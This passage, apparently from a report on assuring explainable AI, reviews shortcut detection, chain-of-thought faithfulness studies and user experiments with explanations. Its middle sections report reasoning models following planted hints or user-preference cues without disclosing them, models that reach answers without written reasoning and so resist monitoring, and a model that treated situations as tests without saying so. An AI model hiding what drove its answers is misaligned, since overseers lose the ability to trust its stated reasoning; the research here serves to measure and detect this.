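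A method called TCAV raised fewer false alarms. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV estimates how much that concept affects an output. It detected the tag and the stripes in models that relied on them and raised no false alarms for normal models, but it missed the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with the tag, more of the top-ranked images had the tag if the model relied on it.

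With either method, someone has to suspect the tag first, to supply examples of it or to pick a tagged image to explain. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer with no such suspicion by comparing the two models' maps for ordinary images. The maps differed for three of the four attribution methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. However, an engineer usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

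*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic reading. It measures how much information explanations contain about a model's reliance on a shortcut, and finds a significant amount even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Both results can be right, because a program can compare explanations and extract information that a person looking at a few of them may not see.

### Whether people found the shortcut

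To see what people could find, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants looked at a dog breed classifier's predictions, most with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These were the median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut:

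| Explanation | Participants with no warning | Participants with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. The explanations were of some use to the others, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their lower rating may reflect general caution.

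The claim that engineers can use the explanations to find shortcuts is therefore two claims, one about shortcuts they already suspect and one about shortcuts they don't. The hospital could test the second, which is harder, by training 20 networks with different planted shortcuts and 20 without. Engineers who don't know which networks have shortcuts would have to identify the shortcut in at least 18 of the 20 that do and raise a false alarm for at most 2 of the 20 that don't.

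### Hints in the question

Language models can produce written reasons for their answers. Reasoning models in particular write a long chain of thought, or written working, before they give a final answer. Researchers can plant a cause for that answer by putting a hint in the question. This doesn't require training a new model, so the result applies to the same model that people use.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

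1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it. One hint attributes the option to a Stanford professor, and another tells the model that it chose this option in an earlier conversation. Others present the option as part of the question's metadata, as the answer an automatic grader expects, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key.
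3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step includes some answers that would have changed without the hint, because models don't always answer the same way twice. Suppose that, in 1,000 questions with four options, 220 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to the two other options. The hint gave no reason to choose those two, so each gained about 20 answers by chance. The hinted option probably did too, which leaves about 200 changes that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 cases, the corrected rate is 60/200, or 30%, instead of 60/220, or 27%.

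The correction matters much more for weak hints. If only 30 answers change to the hinted option and 6 of them mention the hint, the correction raises the rate from 20% to 60%. The correction assumes that chance changes are equally likely to land on any option and that none of them mention the hint.

Other researchers reduce the problem through experimental design. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, and hints at a wrong answer that the model would be unlikely to reach by guessing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks the same question repeatedly. In its example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, which would make the total 622. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts,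 Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. A single attempt could have shown Claude either switching or not switching. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) runs that risk because it samples one response with a cue and one without, at a setting that makes responses vary.

### How often the reasoning mentioned the hint

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. As Young reports, they used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed the hint. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. When the model came to exploit hints more,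 its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's own rates were higher. Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Share with acknowledgement |
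|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young made no correction for chance, but a sixth condition gives a rough idea of how large it would be. In it, Young added no text and only reordered the options to put the chosen wrong one first. Of 5,976 answers, 186 changed to that option. If all those changes were due to chance, and equally many occurred with each of the other hints, the rate for the supposed earlier answer would rise from 35.5% to about 50%, and the rate for unauthorised access from 79% to 84%. The gap between the two rates would narrow to about 34 percentage points.

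DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% in the earlier one to 74.8% in the later one. Young suggests that the later study used more explicit hints and broader criteria for an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. A team that quotes either figure as "the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1" therefore omits most of what determined it.

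Most users also see less of a model's output than these experiments examined. Young searched the working and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but that alone can't plausibly explain differences this large. If a product hides the working, the final answer is the only explanation its users get, so the team should test the final answer.

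### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

When a hint is planted, the true cause of the answer is known, but someone must still judge whether the text reports it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found that the text acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a vote by three language models on the cases where the search found no acknowledgement raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to check whether the answer depended on the hint, found acknowledgement in 69.7%, the figure in the previous study.

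The largest disagreement was over the professor's opinion, where the search with the vote counted 97% of cases as acknowledged and Sonnet counted 54%. In 883 cases only the search with the vote found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. For example, the reasoning might begin by noting that a professor favours B, then go through some physics and conclude that the answer is B. It mentions the professor but presents the physics as the reason. Whether this is faithful depends on the claim being tested, because it supports "the reasoning mentions the hint" but counts against "the reasoning states that the hint affected the answer".

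The choice of judge also changed which model looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the search and vote, but seventh with Sonnet. Nobody labelled a sample of the cases by hand, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate. A hospital running such a test should have people label a few hundred cases.

### Less obvious causes in newer models

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted information about what the user would like to hear. This is closer to ordinary use than hints that point to a wrong option, which are easy to recognise as hints. In one scenario, the question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the planted information identifies the user as liberal or conservative. The information appears either in the user's message or in material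 that a software tool returns, such as emails. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them.

They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They required the reasoning to state an intention to adapt the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. They report the share of preference-following answers whose reasoning states this intention, and the share of all answers that follow the preference without the reasoning stating it. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 60% of those, the second rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

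For all 15 models, the intention appeared in the reasoning more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came through a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. For every model, the intention also appeared more often after a plain summary than after raw material. Raw material is harder to interpret, but in the 11 models checked for this, a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after allowing for clarity.

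Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the same model took no firm position on the same scenario without the planted information. This removes answers the model would have given anyway, but an answer that takes one of two sides can still match the user's preference by chance, and faithful reasoning behind it would contain no intention to adapt. Answers matched the preference in 58% of cases when the message summarised it and in 43% when it came as raw material through a tool. Chance matches may make up a larger share of the matching answers in the tool condition, which would explain part of the gap between the two conditions. Every scenario comes in two versions with opposite preferences, so counting only the answers that switch sides between them would remove many of the chance matches.

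Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. The researchers told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The share of answers that followed the preference without saying so still differed between the message and the tool. With the instruction, this gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning got worse when the preference was in the message.

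The stated reasoning also added little for a reader who already had the rest of the conversation. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to rate how far each answer had been adapted to the user. With the reasoning included, it would rate an adapted answer above an unadapted one about 71% to 73% of the time. Without the reasoning, this fell by at most 2 percentage points.

The strongest models of late 2026 may be worse in this respect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can reach an answer without written steps, a hint can also influence it without leaving any trace in the steps it does write.

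### Predicting what the model will do next

A hint experiment checks whether an explanation reports one cause. Another approach is to use the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, then run the model and count the correct predictions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score explanations written by AI agents. Each agent is a language model that runs explanation tools on another model and describes the results in ordinary prose, which risks repeating the tools' mistakes.

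They trained three models to play Crafter, a survival game, and gave each a different incentive: to look for diamonds, to collect many items or to avoid attacking monsters. Two of these models can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so an explanation based on general knowledge of the game won't be enough. The scoring works like this:

1. The agent explains one of the player's decisions.
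2. A second language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each specifies a change to the game and the action that the explanation implies the player will then take.
3. A program makes each change and runs the player.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the player's actual action.

The second language model chooses the tests, but it doesn't mark them, because the right answers come from running the player.

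Kim and colleagues' own agent splits its draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones before it answers. If the draft says the agent made a stone pickaxe because it needed iron, the agent can remove the iron from the game and see whether the action changes. It drops or rewrites the claims that fail. On 41 scenarios, its explanations scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for an otherwise similar agent without the tests and 0.20 for the best of the other methods. The untested explanations were just as readable, with a fluency score of 0.99.

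An agent that reconsidered its draft without testing anything scored only 0.18, so the gain didn't come from rewriting. It may have come partly from extra practice, because the successful agent ran the player on altered games, as the scoring later did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include an agent with the same number of runs but no targeted tests.

They warn that 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. If all ten statements in an explanation are true, but the second language model misreads two of them when it writes its five predictions, the score could be 0.60. The tests also vary in difficulty, because each explanation determines which changes the player faces. The score is suitable for comparing methods under the same procedure, but not for use in an assurance case as the percentage of statements that are true.

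The score also measures only precision, which is how often an explanation's predictions hold. It does not measure coverage, which is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation makes predictions about, and which Kim and colleagues call generality. The explanation "At a breathing rate of 20, the network would not have flagged this patient" can have perfect precision but cover only one change to one record. A general rule about breathing and blood pressure might cover most patients but be wrong about a tenth of them. A nurse may need either kind of explanation, so a claim should set a minimum for both precision and coverage.

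Kim and colleagues also report an informativeness rating, to guard against explanations that score well by predicting little. This is a poor substitute for coverage, because the untested explanations that scored 0.17 got the same rating, 0.90, as the tested ones. The researchers suggest adding a fixed set of new situations, the same for every explanation, which would measure coverage better.

### When general knowledge is enough

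Kim and colleagues also scored explanations of models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending from tables of data. Each prediction in this test was only whether a change would raise or lower the model's estimate, so guessing would score 0.50. Their agent scored 0.70. A language model with no access to the models' behaviour scored 0.74, because it could use prior knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, which the diabetes model had also learned.

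They exposed the problem by removing the most important input from each dataset (glucose, the number of prior crimes or the loan amount) and retraining the model, the reverse of planting a shortcut. Any explanation that relies on the missing input must then be wrong. The language model without access did worse, although the paper gives its new average as 0.60 in one place and 0.68 in another. On the reoffending data, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The agent that tested its claims scored 0.71, about the same as before. Retraining also changes a model in other ways, so Kim and colleagues treat this as a check on the benchmark rather than a precise measurement.

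The hospital would face the same difficulty. Its network mostly agrees with medical knowledge, so a plausible explanation written without looking at the network could predict its outputs fairly well. Testing explanations on a version of the network that has no access to blood pressure, or one that has learned to use bed code 99, would show whether they are based on the network or only on general medical knowledge.

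### Text descriptions of internal activity

Some causes leave no readable trace in a model's text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted concepts directly in a model's internal activity while it wrote haiku, then showed the requests, reasoning and poems to three leading models and asked what had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking all blamed ordinary engineering faults, such as too little training or shuffled data. When the planted concepts followed a random arrangement, all three recognised the defect as deliberate. Claude named interference with the internal activity as a strong candidate, but the other two still put a different mechanism first. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often models miss the cause.

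Another approach is to describe the internal activity itself in words. The simplest case is a description of one neuron, such as "active for text about passwords". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes three kinds of test for such descriptions. In detection, a judge uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the neuron. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the neuron will be. In input synthesis, the judge writes new texts that should activate it. These tests can refute a description of when the neuron is active, but they don't establish how the neuron affects the output.

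Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of how a description of when a neuron is active can miss its effect on the output. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 pushes the output towards the word "John" in answer to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Testing a description of a neuron's effect requires an intervention, so Shone and Dunlap switch neurons off or move their outputs elsewhere in the network. If "this neuron adds John" is true, switching it off should make "John" less likely in answer to both questions and leave unrelated words mostly unaffected. If nothing changes, either the description is wrong about the effect or other neurons are making up for the loss.

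The same logic applies to larger patterns of activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) read out the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. This shows only that a concept is present, so they also alter concepts to test whether the model's later reasoning depends on them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, automated the translation of a language model's internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of a snapshot of that activity, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. But the training doesn't require the description to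 be true as a person would read it. The two models could in principle settle on a private code in which a sentence about gardening stands for something else.

An accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a description is faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for instance, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing this down. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. This is good evidence that the descriptions help to find a serious planted fault, but a description can be a useful lead and still be wrong in its details.

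Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that this was proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assurance case could similarly use a text description to decide what to investigate, then rely on an intervention to support the claim.

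## Experiments with the people who receive explanations

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. NIST's "meaningful" principle requires that recipients understand the explanations they get, but a team that claims its explanations help people may mean something other than understanding. Nurses in the hypothetical hospital might like the reasons on the screen, understand them, use them to predict the next flag, or make better decisions about when to call a doctor. Researchers have repeatedly found one of these benefits without another, so a team needs separate evidence for each one it claims.

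### Four claims and three levels of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. In the first, the system's intended users do the real task or part of it. In the second, people do a simplified task, and lay people can often stand in for experts. The third replaces human participants with a computed measure, such as the size of a decision tree.

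The third level includes the computed tests in earlier sections and prediction tests in which a language model reads the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level works best after experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated. The hospital's limit on the size of its tree, for example, still needs such an experiment.

| Claim about the nurses | Test | Usual level |
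|---|---|---|
| They like the explanations | Ratings, or a choice between two versions of the screen | Either level with people |
| They understand them | Questions about meaning, such as whether a long bar marks an abnormal reading or an influential one | Simplified task |
| They can predict the model with them | Forward simulation, or naming a change that would cancel a flag | Simplified task |
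| They decide better because of them | Decisions with and without explanations, with nurses assigned at random | Real task |

In the last test, the comparison group should see the flags without the reasons, so that the effect of the flags isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing computed explanations with ones people wrote.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

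*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 paid online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used two or eight inputs, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

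The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input version with its formula hidden, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

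Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, but with it the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

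These results matter for the hospital's training claim, which relies on forward simulation. In that test, a nurse gets a point for correctly predicting the model's output, even when the output is wrong. To catch the mistake on the ward, she has to look at the patient and disagree with the model. A high score is therefore evidence that she can predict the model's flags, but not that she'll notice when one is wrong.

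The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants weren't estate agents. The researchers also point out that they could design the misleading apartment only because they could read the formula. Seeing the formula distracted the participants, but it would help a developer look for faults.

### A simplified task that favoured the wrong explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage. One kind showed photographs of similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI judged 75% of the plates correctly.

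In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
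| Real task: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that ran only the simplified task would have found no difference in prediction scores and would have chosen the photographs because people liked them. A team that ran the real task and then asked people which explanation they preferred would have chosen the ingredients, even though people were much worse at catching errors with the ingredients than with the photographs.

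Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but not to judge a plate of food. When reading the list of ingredients seemed like hard work, they may have just accepted the AI's recommendation.

The study is weaker evidence that explanations improved decisions overall. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, against 68% for people who saw only the recommendations, but the second group had only 19 people. The reported statistics also imply that the researchers treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the result looks more certain than it is. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem because it compared each person with themselves. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and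 got the same main results.

### Accepting more outputs, right and wrong

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system chooses between two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects its answer chooses the other one, and that it is right in 80 of 100 cases. Suppose also that explanations raise the acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%.

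| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 12 |

The claim that people make more correct decisions passes, but the claim that they catch more of the system's errors fails. The explanations also made people slightly worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, shrinking the gap between the two acceptance rates from 30 percentage points to 25. Most of the improvement comes from people accepting more outputs, both right and wrong. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would make even more correct decisions, 80 in total, but would miss all 20 errors.

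The explanations prevent 12 wrongful rejections but add 4 accepted errors, so they do more harm than good if an accepted error is more than three times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A missed emergency could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary call to a doctor.

Whether explanations improve decisions also depends on the system's accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, they help only if the system is right more than about 57% of the time. For a group of patients where it is right only half the time, explanations would lower the share of correct decisions from 65% to 62.5%. The hospital's overall share could therefore rise while the patients for whom the system is least accurate get worse care.

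Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a pattern like this in a large experiment. They noticed that earlier studies mostly used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it looked helpful. They recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

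On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't improve on this, with accuracy at 88%. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern didn't hold for the book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

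Even explanations prepared by an expert didn't make people significantly more accurate on the beer reviews than seeing only the AI's confidence. But 70% of the people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason. It reanalyzed the sentiment task and found that the explanations contained little information that people didn't already have. Explanations did improve decisions on a second task, spotting deceptive texts. The paper suggests first trying a task without explanations to find out what information people lack, then choosing explanations that supply it.

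### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians, from 13 US states, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. McKnight's Senior Living reports that each clinician read two written cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with systematically biased predictions.

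Clinicians were correct about 73% of the time before the AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model without explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when explanations accompanied the biased predictions. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

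This result is troubling because the explanations showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An assurance team could have found the explanations faithful and still been wrong to claim that clinicians would use them to catch a biased model. The rise of 4.4 points isn't good evidence for explanations either, because it is measured against a baseline without AI and so includes the benefit of the predictions.

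### Trials and reviews since 2025

The systems in these experiments are now old, but the largest recent synthesis gives little evidence that newer explanations do better. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 compared with the same kind of AI without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would add about 0.9 of a point.

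Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies but 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also did not differ significantly between explanations that gave feature attributions, similar examples or statements of what would change the output.

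Studies of clinicians are mixed too. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and then to 88.5% with explanations, but the second gain was not significant. The neurosurgeons saw the explanations last, so extra time with the same scans could account for part of that gain.

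Explanations can change people's behaviour a lot while having little effect on their average accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. People relied on the AI more when they saw these explanations, mostly in cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The fluent explanations had the same problem that Bansal and colleagues had found with highlighted words, and a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer in seconds.

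Other results are positive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found that explanations improved performance in an experiment where 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate each prediction to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked became better judges of their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. This suggests that explanations can also help people decide whose judgement to rely on before they see a particular answer.

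Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that many results are poor because participants had little chance to learn. They reanalysed 74 studies and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 studies gave feedback in any condition. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

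The idea is plausible, since people can't learn when to distrust an explanation without finding out when it was wrong. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and the ones that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The measure also compares the team with the better of the person and the AI working alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams outperformed both the people and the AI alone, but the teams did just as well without explanations.

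The hospital would find it hard to give nurses feedback on the ward. If a nurse calls a doctor and prompt treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the correct flag looks like a false alarm. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. The hospital could instead train nurses on old records with known outcomes, provided it excludes cases where treatment might have changed the outcome or has doctors review those cases.

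### How rarely researchers test people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers about explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read these and found that 128 included a test of an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the total.

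The true share is almost certainly higher. The search didn't include the phrase "user study", and Suh and colleagues counted every paper it missed as one without human tests. The abstract by Bansal and colleagues uses the phrase "user studies" and the one by Buçinca and colleagues uses "online experiments", so the search as published would have missed both. Nauta and colleagues read the papers in their review instead of relying on keywords, and found studies with people for more than a fifth of the new methods. Suh and colleagues note that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have included human tests.

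Their observations about the 128 papers are more useful than the percentage. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors the method was for. Some only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between it and an alternative with obvious errors. An assurance team that cites "validated with users" from a published paper should check which of the four claims the user study tested, because the study may have shown only that users liked the method.

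### What interviews with clinicians add

Interviews help a team find out what to test. A nurse might tell the hospital that she never scrolls down to the reasons, or that the time of the last blood pressure reading would be more useful than a list of causes. An experiment comparing two versions of the screen can't reveal a third that nobody has thought of. Interviews can also suggest why an experiment came out as it did. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the food task, one of them often judged the plate first and used the AI's photographs only to confirm the answer.

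A clinician's account of how she would use an explanation is not evidence that she uses it that way. Approval is also a poor guide to performance. The imaging review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave one kind of heat map high ratings for trust and understandability. Such a survey can support the claim that clinicians like the maps, but not that they diagnose better with them.

Thinking aloud can also change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. In the food task, most people who worked silently preferred the list of ingredients, but 8 of the 11 who thought aloud preferred the photographs, as people had in the simplified task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The 11 people were mostly graduate students, and with so few the difference could be due to chance. But the risk still matters for a hospital that asks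 a nurse to sit in a quiet room and discuss a screen she normally glances at between patients.

Self-reports give some evidence of whether explanations help. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the length of pregnancies from ultrasound images, and the estimates of those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. The hospital could therefore use complaints about the explanations to decide which nurses or which kinds of flag to test first.

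### Stand-ins, short sessions and averages

Most of the large experiments used paid online workers. These experiments can show how people handle an unfamiliar formula or a persuasive paragraph. But a nurse has knowledge that lets her reject a bad reason, and she has less time and more at stake. These differences could make explanations more or less useful to her. Using professionals doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. The clinicians in the ultrasound study had no training in that task, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

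An experiment needs suitable cases as well as suitable people. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A participant who accepted all the advice would have had a perfect score, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. The hospital's test needs enough wrong flags to measure how often nurses accept them. With only 20 wrong flags, an acceptance rate of 40% would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

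Short sessions don't show what happens once the novelty has worn off. Nurses may learn which reasons to distrust, or they may stop reading the reasons after a month of correct flags. The hospital could repeat its test after one month and again after six, with new patients each time.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. In the ultrasound study, the AI's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations made no significant further difference on average, but some clinicians improved with them and others got worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed predictions and explanations in stages within each decision to separate their effects, and concluded that different tasks may need different kinds of support. A hospital should report results separately for experienced and new nurses, and for day and night shifts, if it has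 enough participants. Choosing the groups after seeing the results is risky, because with enough groups at least one will probably look unusual by chance.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposed using simulations instead. A team today could test hundreds of versions of the screen overnight by asking a language model to play the nurse.

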